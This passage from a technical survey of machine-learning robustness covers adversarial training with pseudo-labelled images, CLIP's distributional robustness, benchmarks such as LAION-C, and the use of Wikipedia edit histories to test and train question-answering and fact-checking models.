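The second part does not involve the correct label, so a network can learn to reduce it on unlabelled images. It is also the larger part. One earlier model trained against attacks scored 87% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images but 46% under attack. For each image x, the best version of the method minimises

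loss(x) = −log p(ŷ | x′) + λ·KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′))

Here ŷ is the pseudo-label (or the true label, if there is one), x′ is the most damaging edit a short search can find, and λ is 5. The first term trains the model to predict the right class despite the edit, and the second trains it to make the same prediction with and without the edit.

The table compares networks of the same 34-layer design. TRADES, the best earlier method, used no extra images.

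| Images added | No attack | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Adding 200,000 images raised accuracy by 5 points under the standard attack but by less than 1 point under the strongest. A deeper network of 106 layers benefited more from the same images and reached 56.3% accuracy under the strongest attack. Adding 500,000 images was harmful overall. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the lower-ranked images, many of which do not resemble anything in CIFAR-10.

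Wrong pseudo-labels were probably not the main cause. In a separate test, the method beat training on labelled images alone by 6.3 points even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. An image with the wrong label can still help a network learn to keep its prediction steady when a few pixels change. Ordinary training was much more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels, losing about 0.8 points of accuracy for each percentage point increase in them. Label quality may therefore matter more for natural variations, where naming the object correctly is often the hard part.

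### Why robustness takes more examples but not more labels

At the same time, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how many examples such training needs in a simple setting. Each example x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1:

x = y·μ + noise

The vector μ is the same for every example, and the noise is Gaussian and independent in each of the d numbers. A simple classifier averages yᵢxᵢ over the training examples to get a vector θ, then predicts the sign of θ · x. With few examples, θ contains a little leftover noise in every position. This hardly matters for ordinary inputs, where its effects mostly cancel. But an attacker who may change each number by ε can lower the score by

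ε·(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d|)

and in this sum the leftover noise adds up instead of cancelling. Robustness therefore requires a cleaner θ, which takes more examples.

Let n₀ be the number of labelled examples that brings the ordinary error down to at most one third. With labelled data only, an error under attack of at most 0.1% takes about

n₀ · 4ε²·√(d/n₀)

examples, and an earlier theorem shows that no method can manage with far fewer. Carmon and colleagues proved that n₀ labels are enough if there are also n₀ · 288ε²·√(d/n₀) unlabelled examples. Suppose that n₀ is 100, that ε²·√(d/n₀) is also 100, and that this is large enough for the theorem to apply. A developer then needs either 40,000 labelled examples or 100 labelled and 2.88 million unlabelled ones. The larger constant may only reflect a cautious proof.

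The proof works because pseudo-labels can be useful even when many are wrong. The first classifier assigns a pseudo-label ŷᵢ to each unlabelled example, and the new θ is

θ = (average of ŷᵢyᵢ)·μ + average of ŷᵢ·noiseᵢ

If a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the first average is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The signal shrinks to a third of its size but still points along μ, while the noise term approaches zero as the number of examples grows. Predictions depend only on the direction of θ, not its length.

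Irrelevant examples are a bigger problem. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples are relevant to the task, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α, so the total needed grows by a factor of 1/α². By this rule, 500,000 images of which 60% are relevant are about as useful as 180,000 relevant ones. Enlarging a collection can therefore make it less useful if too few of the added images are relevant, which is consistent with the loss Uesato and colleagues found.

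Carmon and colleagues also took 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but got a better result. Accuracy under attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The classifier they used to select images had an eleventh class for images that fit none of the other ten, which probably kept out more irrelevant images. The two teams also used different networks and losses, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

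When the team used the same 500,000 images for ordinary training, without any attacks, the classifier reached 96.4% accuracy on normal images but 0% under attack, so the images did not make it robust without a loss that penalized unstable predictions. In a separate experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the team hid the labels of 531,000 extra images. Training with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%, and restoring the true labels added only another 0.4 points.

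### Noisy Student and the natural tests

Neither team tested natural shifts. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) did in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, using JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images. JFT has labels, but the researchers ignored them. Instead, a small classifier trained on ImageNet assigned each image to an ImageNet class. The team discarded images with a confidence below 0.3, kept at most the 130,000 most confident per class, and repeated images in classes that had fewer. This produced 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique, so the method used only about a quarter of the collection.

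A larger network, the teacher, then labelled the selected images, and a student at least as large learned from these and the labelled ImageNet photographs together:

loss = average of ℓ(yᵢ, student(xᵢ)) + average of ℓ(ỹⱼ, student(x̃ⱼ))

where yᵢ are true labels and ỹⱼ are the teacher's. The teacher saw each image unaltered. The student saw it after random edits to position, colour and contrast, and with random parts of the network switched off. It therefore had to give the teacher's answer under harder conditions. The trained student then became the next teacher, and three such rounds gave ImageNet accuracies of 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%.

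| EfficientNet-L2 trained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet only | 85.5% | 49.6% | 66.6% |
| ImageNet and pseudo-labelled JFT | 88.4% | 83.7% | 77.8% |

The ImageNet-A result was a large advance at the time. The previous best score was 61.0%, from a network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images with their tags. But much of the gain came with higher accuracy in general. Taori and colleagues found that strong models gain at least 8 points on ImageNet-A per point on ImageNet. At that rate, the 2.9-point gain on ImageNet predicts at least 23 of the 34 points gained on ImageNet-A. The same training also produced the EfficientNet-L2 that had so little effective robustness on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-C, the student had another advantage, because the random edits to its training images included changes of brightness and contrast, which are among the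 test's corruptions.

The edits to the student's images also account for part of the gain on ImageNet itself. With a smaller network, Noisy Student raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%, but only to 84.3% when the researchers removed the edits and the random switching from the unlabelled images. For another small network, a sixteenth of the unlabelled images provided most of the benefit, raising accuracy from 83.2% to 83.9%, compared with 84.0% for all of them. Xie and colleagues note that a larger network might benefit more from the remaining images.

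Pseudo-labeling tends to mislabel or discard the pictures from which the student could learn most. If the teacher takes an alligator in murky water for a cliff, the student learns the same mistake, and if the teacher is unsure, the confidence filter removes the picture. The researchers reduced the damage by using soft pseudo-labels, which record the teacher's probability for every class instead of only its first choice. On images where the teacher had low confidence, single-class labels could lower accuracy, but soft labels did not.

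### Testing what made CLIP robust

CLIP learns from captions, so it needs no teacher. When it appeared in 2021, its accuracy fell only about 6 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost 12. CLIP's developers had changed several things at once, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out which one caused the smaller drop. The possible causes were the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the contrastive loss and the text prompts CLIP uses to classify.

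Taori and colleagues' experiments with random fractions of ImageNet had already ruled out the number of images alone as the cause. To test captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's photographs came from Flickr, so the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images from there. This text named the correct class in 94% of cases. They trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the class labels of the same images. When they plotted accuracy on shifted tests against accuracy on ImageNet, both networks fell on about the same line. Starting from OpenAI's text network, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

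This comparison is limited because a CLIP model trained on only half a million captioned photographs is weak. The best version scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the ImageNet classes. With scores this low, a modest benefit from captions would be hard to see.

The second experiment used a larger dataset, YFCC-15M, which has 14.8 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues compared one such model with a network that learned from the images alone, using SimCLR. To turn this network into a classifier without a language model, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose caption named exactly one class, and trained the network on those images with the class names as labels.

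| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images and full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Since the two score nearly the same when trained on the same images, CLIP's way of learning from language cannot be the main source of its robustness. The other possible causes also made little difference. More than a hundred variations of the prompts changed accuracy but improved effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with several contrastive methods also had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the kind of images matters most, and that captions help mainly by making varied images easy to collect.

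Later work by Shi, Carlini and colleagues on the choice of ordinary test weakens part of this conclusion, because some of the apparent advantage of YFCC images over ImageNet images may come from that choice. The finding about captions is more reliable, because both models in that comparison were trained on the same images.

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) give a theoretical argument that captions should help in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*. A photograph and a sketch of a dog often have similar captions, so matching images to text teaches a network to ignore the picture's style. Cropping and recolouring do not do this, since an edited photograph still looks like a photograph. They also proved that if a method has no information about the conditions in which people will use a model, it cannot learn a representation that is reliably better than one that gives the same output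 for every image. The disagreement with Fang and colleagues may be smaller than it seems, because searching captions for the word "dog" also gives sketches and photographs the same label, so the SimCLR network still received the part of the caption that this argument relies on.

The training objective can also matter. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, joined pictures of handwritten digits to small photographs so that, during training, the digit always indicated the photograph's class. They then broke this link, trained a new final layer and tested how well the networks classified the photographs. Networks trained with labels scored 51.5%, close to chance for two classes, while contrastive networks averaged 86.1%. The networks trained with labels had learned the easy digits instead of the photographs. This case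 is extreme and artificial, but web collections may contain milder versions.

### Removing the training images that resemble the tests

If the kind of images matters most, CLIP may do well on drawings simply because its training data contain very similar drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 69% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained a near-duplicate, but 35% when the closest LAION image was quite different.

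A correlation like this does not prove that the similar images cause the success, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. The researchers therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started with 200 million LAION images, from which they had already removed near-repetitions, and added ImageNet's training photographs. Similarity s was the cosine similarity between the image vectors of an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x for which

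s(t, x) > max s(t, z), with z ranging over ImageNet's training images

Suppose a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet photograph. The rule then removes a LAION drawing of a violin that scores 0.8 against the sketch and keeps a drawing of a cello that scores 0.5. After this filtering, no test image has a closer match in LAION than in ImageNet.

| Training data | LAION images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
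|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% | 44.0% |
| Without near matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Without near matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% | 45.1% |
| Without near matches to six tests | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% | 44.4% |

The similar images helped, but they explain only a small part of CLIP's accuracy on drawings. The model trained without near matches to ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. A model trained only on ImageNet with that score would be expected to reach about 14% on the sketches, but this one reached 44.8%. Removing near matches to ImageNet-A and ObjectNet made almost no difference. Few LAION images were closer to these tests than ImageNet's own photographs were, so there was little to remove.

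Mayilvahanan and colleagues cautioned that CLIP could still have learned what drawings look like in general from the images that remained. Their rule removed about 4% of the LAION images and left many drawings behind, including less similar drawings of the same objects. Testing whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen would require removing every drawing. In 2023 the team considered this impractical because it requires a nearly perfect classifier and a decision about borderline cases, such as a photograph of a tattoo.

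Largely the same group then attempted it in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and extracted LAION-Natural (photographs) and LAION-Rendition (renditions) from LAION-400M. They trained CLIP models on these collections and concluded that much of CLIP's success with a seemingly unfamiliar style depends on training on examples of that style.

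The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise drawings without training on near-copies of the test pictures, but it does need to train on some drawings. The main advantage of a large web collection is that it includes drawings without anyone having to look for them. It would not reliably include variations that are rare on the web, such as a cyclist on an unlit road in the rain.

### Selecting images automatically

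Much of a web collection may still be unnecessary. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed the LAION images least similar to the test sets, and found that they could discard half of the 200 million without lowering CLIP's accuracy on these tests. They published a collection of 100 million images chosen this way. Because they used the test images to choose it, high scores on those tests are not independent evidence of robustness.

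Meta's DINOv2 (2023) applies the same idea without using test images. Meta started with about 1.2 billion web images and several curated collections, including ImageNet and a set of landmark photographs. It converted every image into a vector with a pretrained network, removed near-duplicates, and retrieved the web images closest to the curated ones. The final collection had 142 million images. Unlike the text searches of LAION, this method didn't require anyone to name a variation, although people had chosen the curated collections used as seeds.

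For comparison, the developers trained the same network on 142 million images drawn at random from the same web source. After they trained a final layer on ImageNet's labels, the network scored 83.3% on ImageNet and 59.4% on ImageNet-A. With the same number of selected images, it scored 85.8% and 73.9%, which is strong evidence against relying on quantity alone. However, the selection may have helped by supplying more pictures of ImageNet's subjects rather than more varied conditions. Training on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, with none from the web source, gave 73.5% on ImageNet-A.

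Retrieval limits variety because images close to the seeds tend to share their typical features. For DINOv3 (2025), Meta also used clustering to select from about 17 billion public Instagram images. It grouped the images into clusters, grouped those into larger clusters, and sampled evenly across them so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. Meta then mixed these images with retrieved ones and existing datasets. In its tests, accuracy rose from DINOv2 to DINOv3 on ImageNet-R (81.1% to 91.1%), ImageNet-A (81.7% to 86.9%) and ObjectNet (66.4% to 79.0%). The network had also grown from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and the training method had changed, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the new selection method.

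### Tests that web-trained models have not already seen

High scores on the older tests are also harder to interpret for web-trained models, which may have seen similar images in training. *LAION-C* searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found images like those in the benchmark.

Their own six distortions should hardly ever occur on the web. These include rebuilding a picture from small tiles that are themselves photographs, cutting it into bent vertical lines, and covering it with stickers taken from other images. To check that the distorted images were less familiar, they calculated the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the features of two image collections differ more. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new test.

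Across 58 models, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at high severity, while on LAION-C it fell steeply and varied much more from model to model. LAION-C might be unfairly hard, since its distortions could destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To test this, the researchers trained one large model on images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after training on it |
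|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Photographic tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The distorted images evidently retain enough information for a model trained on such distortions to recognize them. The experiment also shows that familiarity alone can raise scores, by more than 40 points for stickers and vertical lines. The researchers therefore ask others not to train on LAION-C, except for analysis.

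Nineteen people also classified the distorted pictures, in 11,400 trials. They did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines, but the best model did far better than the best person on stickers, overlapping shapes and the checkerboard. Models and people tended to fail on different pictures, which suggests that the models' success does not come from seeing the way people do.

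LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models trained on web images only because they are so artificial. Natural conditions are harder to keep unfamiliar, because almost any condition that a camera can record is already somewhere on the web. Testing how a model copes with a natural condition it has never seen therefore requires removing that condition from the training data. LAION-Natural, for example, excludes drawings.

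## Turning Wikipedia edits into training and test pairs

Wikipedia stores every past version of every article, so a program can retrieve any paragraph from before and after an edit. The two versions are about the same subject and usually share most of their words, and nobody made the change to test a model. The edit history already links each version to the next, whereas with tourist photographs, software first had to identify which pictures showed the same building.

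Wikipedia's edit history doesn't reliably show whether an edit changed the facts. In articles about COVID-19, one edit replaced "stringent" with "drastic" in a sentence about travel restrictions in China, which is a label-preserving change for most questions about the outbreak. Another edit raised the number of confirmed cases in Germany from 349 to 444, a label-changing edit for any question about the number of cases. Researchers have mined both kinds, but mostly in separate projects.

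### Finding edits that keep the answer

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used label-preserving edits to test reading comprehension, the task of answering a question from a given passage. They started from nine datasets with passages from English Wikipedia, including two versions of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Their program works in four steps:

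1. It collects every past version of the articles behind a dataset's test passages, strips out the formatting and splits the text into paragraphs.
2. It compares each version with the one just before it and keeps the paragraphs that someone modified. Both versions of a paragraph must be longer than 500 characters, a limit taken from SQuAD.
3. It looks for the dataset's passages among the earlier versions and takes the edited version that followed. If a passage occurs several times, the program picks one occurrence at random.
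4. It keeps an edited passage if, for at least one question, all the recorded correct answers still appear in the text.

The models then answer the same questions from the original and the edited passages. The method needs no new labels, because annotators had already written the questions and answers.

The fourth step is meant to ensure that the edit preserves the label, but it only checks for certain words. If an editor changes "Anna beat Maria" to "Maria beat Anna", the name "Anna" is still there but no longer answers the question of who won. To see how often edits made a question unanswerable, two people answered questions about 210 edited SQuAD passages on which at least one model had failed, and a third settled disagreements. They found the right answer in 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the edit may have made the question unanswerable, so the model's failure is not good evidence of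 a weakness.

### Small average losses

Wu and colleagues tested 42 models. Sixteen were encoder-only models, meaning BERT and its relatives, which pick out a stretch of the passage as the answer. The researchers trained these on SQuAD. The others were four sizes of Flan-T5, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and 22 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The score for the encoder-only models was F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. Robustness was the relative change in score:

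relative change = (score on edited passages − score on originals) / score on originals

On SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, the encoder-only models' performance fell by between 0.2% and 1.0%. On SQuAD 2.0, which also has questions that the passage cannot answer, it fell by between 0.4% and 1.5% overall. The largest loss on the answerable questions was 3.06%, while ten of the 16 models did slightly better on the unanswerable ones after the edits. Most of the larger models tested on the full SQuAD sets were about as steady, although Falcon-7B lost 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

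Losses were larger on the other seven datasets, where the researchers tested 13 language models and counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

| Dataset | Type of question | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | −3.9% |
| HotpotQA | Combines facts from several articles | −4.7% |
| TyDi QA | Answer is a phrase in the passage | −8.6% |
| AdversarialQA (three sets) | Written to defeat earlier models | −11.0% to −12.7% |
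| DROP | Counting, arithmetic and comparison | −22.2% |

The DROP result is less certain than it looks because a model often has to calculate the answer, so finding a "3" somewhere in the edited passage is weak evidence that 3 is still correct. BoolQ's yes/no questions have no answer phrase to look for. People checked edited passages only for SQuAD 2.0, so some of the losses on other datasets may come from edits that changed the correct answer. The DROP losses also ranged from 8% for one small Llama model to 43% for an even smaller one, possibly because the test had few questions.

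### What happens when researchers select the failures

An average loss of 1% can hide many individual failures, because most edits have little to do with the question and gains on some questions offset losses on others. Wu and colleagues therefore built two challenge sets from the SQuAD edits. They tested each pair of versions in both orders, treating first the earlier version and then the later one as the original. For each order, they counted how often the encoder-only models answered correctly from the original passage but failed on the edited one, and they kept the order with more such failures. They then dropped every question with no such failures, which left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

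| Model | Relative change, all edited SQuAD 1.1 passages | Relative change, 234 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.6% | −32.4% |
| DeBERTa-large | −0.5% | −15.2% |
| Flan-T5 XL | −1.0% | −11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4% | −15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4% | −13.2% |

A selection like this would produce large drops in score even if edits made no difference on average. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 20 it is right before the edit and wrong after it, and on another 20 it is wrong before and right after. Its overall score stays the same. But its score on the first 20 falls from 100% to 0%, and so does its score on the second 20 if the two versions are swapped. The challenge sets therefore cannot show how often edits harm a model, or that the newer version of a passage is harder than the older one.

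The results are more informative for Flan-T5 and the language models, which were not used in the selection. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the questions from SQuAD 1.1, a difference of 17 questions. Models of very different designs evidently struggle with some of the same edits. For example, one passage about alumni of the University of Chicago names Jon Corzine as a chief executive of Goldman Sachs. The edited version lists nine more people, one of whom was chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs and chief executive of another firm. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered Corzine with the original passage but chose the chief operating officer with the edited one.

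### Which edits cause failures

Wu and colleagues also compared 384 failures from SQuAD 2.0 with 384 successes. They counted an edit as a failure if at least one of the 16 encoder-only models answered correctly before it and wrongly after it, and as a success if all 16 were right both times. Annotators sorted samples of the edits into eight types, including copy editing, added detail and vandalism. The mix of types was similar in both groups, so edits that improved an article could cause errors as easily as edits that damaged it. The number of bytes changed was also almost unrelated to failure.

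The location of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the edit had changed the sentence containing the answer in 65.5% of failures and 28.5% of successes. The odds of such a change were almost five times as high for failures (0.655/0.345 = 1.90) as for successes (0.285/0.715 = 0.40). Copy editing was the most common type of edit, present in over 40% of failures, apparently because it changes answer sentences more often than other types do.

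Someone looking for difficult test questions could start with edits to the answer sentence, but searching only those edits would miss about a third of the failures. In the Goldman Sachs example, the failure comes from a new distractor, not from a change to the words about Corzine.

### Retraining on edited passages

The same pipeline can produce training data. It extracted 5,262 edited passages with 22,033 questions from the 392 articles used in SQuAD 1.1's training set, and a similar number of passages for SQuAD 2.0. Wu and colleagues added these to the ordinary training data and retrained six encoder-only models. The table shows F1 on the 234 selected questions.

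| Model | Original passages, before and after retraining | Edited passages, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 |
| BERT-large | 83.7 → 80.1 | 70.2 → 67.5 |
| SpanBERT-large | 88.2 → 86.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 89.6 → 90.9 | 78.8 → 81.1 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 |

Four models improved on the edited passages and two got worse. On the 442 questions from SQuAD 2.0, all six improved, by 1.5 to 4.5 points. Relative change makes some of these gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT's loss shrank from 32% to 18%, but its score on the original passages fell 7.0 points, while its score on the edited ones rose only 4.3.

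The selection of questions may also explain some of the improvement. The first set of trained models tended to get these questions right in one version and wrong in the other, and some of those results were luck. A second training run on exactly the same data would probably do a little worse on the original passages and a little better on the edited ones. The researchers report no such run, so the benefit of the mined edits is uncertain.

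They also retrained models on 13 kinds of synthetic edit, such as random character swaps, simulated scanning errors, deleted words and synonyms. This helped with natural edits as well, sometimes more than training on natural edits did. The result differs from Taori and colleagues' finding that, for images, robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones. It also differs from an earlier result in machine translation, which used spelling errors taken from edit histories. Synthetic edits may be easier to produce in quantity, because a program can alter any passage in any number of ways, whereas mining depends on what editors happened to change. But the missing comparison matters here too, because if retraining alone raises scores on the selected questions, almost any added data will appear to help.

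### Passages that have drifted from the training data

Most language models were trained on Wikipedia, so they may have memorized an older version of a passage. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, examined whether accuracy falls as a passage diverges from the version in the training data. They used six datasets and eight models with public training data and up to 13 billion parameters. They dropped the 500-character rule and kept every edited version of a passage.

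For each edited passage, the researchers searched the model's training data for Wikipedia text under the same article title. They converted the texts to vectors and recorded the highest similarity. They then left out questions the model could answer without the passage and compared accuracy across ten bands of similarity.

Accuracy generally fell as similarity decreased. On BoolQ, OLMo 2 7B scored 71.1% on passages with a similarity above 0.9 but 12.5% on those between 0.1 and 0.2. The decline was gentler on HotpotQA. People also answered questions from four of the datasets, and their accuracy did not fall consistently, so the less similar passages generally still contained the answers.

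A score of 12.5% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions. The model could score this low because the researchers had left out the questions it answered correctly without the passage. If it ignored the passage, it would usually get the remaining yes/no questions wrong and score close to zero. The low score is consistent with a model that repeats the answer it gives without the passage when the passage is unfamiliar. The lowest band may also have contained few questions, since one correct answer out of eight would give the same percentage.

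### VitaminC and edits that change the facts

A fact-checking model has a serious fault if it falls back on an earlier belief when the facts have changed. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) mined such changes from Wikipedia edits to train fact-checking models in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. Given a claim and a sentence of evidence, a model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it.

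The pool contained about 200 million revisions to the 5,000 most-viewed English articles in January 2020, the articles these referred to, articles about COVID-19, and those used in FEVER, an existing fact-checking dataset. A BERT classifier, trained on a small set of hand-labelled edits, selected about 305,000 edited sentences that seemed likely to contain a factual change. Annotators checked all of them and accepted 107,056, or 35%.

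A group of 70 native English speakers then wrote and reviewed the claims. For each edit they wrote two claims if they could, one that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and one for which the verdicts were the other way round. One edit raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. In simplified form, the claims were:

| Claim | Evidence before the edit: 4.7 million | Evidence after the edit: 5.264 million |
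|---|---|---|
| The Prius sold less than 5 million units | Supported | Refuted |
| The Prius sold more than 5 million units | Refuted | Supported |

If an edit only added or removed information, annotators wrote a single claim, and one of the two sentences would leave it unsettled.

This design prevents a model from succeeding by reading the claim alone. In FEVER, the wording of a claim often gives away whether it is true, and a classifier that saw no evidence reached 61.7% accuracy. In the new dataset, VitaminC, such a classifier reached only 50% on the claims from real edits, the same as always answering "supports". Schuster and colleagues also told annotators to avoid copying exact phrases and numbers. For example, a claim of "more than 400" cases requires the model to compare 400 with 444 instead of just finding a matching number.

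### Real edits and written revisions

VitaminC contains 488,904 claim-evidence pairs, of which 325,724 come from real Wikipedia edits. The other 163,180, a third of the total, come from revisions that annotators wrote for the dataset. The annotators took claims from FEVER and rewrote the evidence to reverse the correct verdict. Schuster and colleagues call these revisions synthetic, although people wrote them.

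They added the written revisions because real edits concentrate on facts that change often or need correcting. In a sample of 100 claims from each part, 48% of those from real edits concerned quantities, compared with 9% of those from written revisions. Details about people and other entities were the subject of 23% of the claims from real edits and 58% of those from written revisions. About 15% of the claims from real edits concerned COVID-19.

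The main experiments used ALBERT, a relative of BERT with fewer parameters. The table shows accuracy for its larger version. The adversarial fact-checking test consists of claims that people devised to cause errors in models trained on FEVER. ANLI is an adversarial test of inference, in which a model must decide whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Training data | FEVER | Real edits in VitaminC | Adversarial fact-checking | ANLI |
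|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.5% | 58.6% | 72.6% | 36.0% |
| VitaminC | 76.0% | 88.6% | 82.5% | 42.7% |
| Both | 96.1% | 88.9% | 80.9% | 40.3% |

The paper's main results are that training on VitaminC alone raises accuracy by 10 points on adversarial fact-checking and 6 on adversarial inference. It also lowers accuracy on FEVER by 20 points. Training on both VitaminC and FEVER avoids almost all of that loss and still gives gains of about 8 and 4 points. ANLI, the adversarial inference test, has three possible answers, so even the best score here is less than 10 points above guessing.

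In another experiment, Schuster and colleagues kept the training set at 100,000 examples and varied the share from VitaminC. The model did better on adversarial fact-checking as that share increased, so the gains do not simply come from having more data.

They also measured how often a model changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when the evidence was changed to favour the opposite verdict. The smaller ALBERT did so in 56% of cases after training on FEVER alone and in 86% after training on both FEVER and VitaminC. But the altered evidence in this test is the same type as the written revisions in VitaminC, so the model had trained on very similar examples. No experiment trained a model on the real edits alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from mining Wikipedia and how much from the revisions that annotators wrote.

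### Sorting the two kinds of edit automatically

The annotators' labels for which edits changed a fact can also be used to train a classifier to sort future edits. Schuster and colleagues first tried a simple rule that treats large edits as factual, which reached an F1 of 63.6 out of 100. An ALBERT model that read both versions of the sentence reached 83.2. Edit size is a poor guide because changing a single digit can reverse a verdict, and swapping the order of death and recovery figures changes no facts.

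Training on changes made by programs was not a good substitute for training on real edits. PAWS is a dataset of Wikipedia sentences that programs altered by swapping words or by translating the sentences into another language and back. A classifier trained on PAWS did very well on PAWS but scored only 60.5 on real edits, below the simple rule.

### Changed numbers in claims and in evidence

Almost half of VitaminC's real edits change a number. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used these edits to test whether a model that handles altered claims also handles altered evidence. They selected 11,887 test examples, including 5,227 pairs in which one claim appears with both versions of an edited sentence, only one of which supports it.

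Their main model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on QuanTemp, a collection of real-world numerical claims, and on versions of those claims in which a program had altered the numbers. They trained a second copy on about 16,000 VitaminC examples and a third on both sets of data.

Pair accuracy, the stricter of the two measures, counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A model that ignored the evidence would give the same verdict both times, so it would be right on half of the individual examples in these pairs but have a pair accuracy of zero.

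| Training | VitaminC accuracy | VitaminC pair accuracy | QuanTemp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 91.0% | 84.3% | not reported |
| QuanTemp with altered claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on altered claims made the model much worse at handling altered evidence. It wrongly confirmed a claim in 31.5% of pairs, up from 8.4% before training. For example, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. Aarnes and Setty conclude that it had learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal. That check works on their altered claims, which move the number away from the one in the evidence, but not on claims that set an upper or lower limit. A prompt that explained the mistake recovered only about half of the lost pair accuracy.

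Training on VitaminC fixed the problem, though the table understates the untrained model's accuracy. The scoring program could not read 704 of the untrained model's answers and counted them as errors. On the rest, the model was 96.7% accurate. It also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning for each example, while the trained copies gave only a verdict. Training on VitaminC may therefore have taught the model to answer quickly and in the right format as much as to compare numbers.

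The researchers' data-cleaning software normally removed examples with repeated claims. This would have discarded one example from each pair and reduced the VitaminC training sample from 16,000 to 7,987, so they changed the software to treat examples as duplicates only if both the claim and the correct verdict matched.

### Why training needs both kinds of edit

If all the edits in a training set have the same effect on the answer, a model can learn to react to the presence of an edit without understanding it. Suppose that a model can detect that a number or phrase has been altered, perhaps because the claim and the evidence no longer match in form, but cannot tell what the alteration means. If a share q of the edits reverse the verdict and the model predicts a reversal with probability p, its average loss is

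−q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p)

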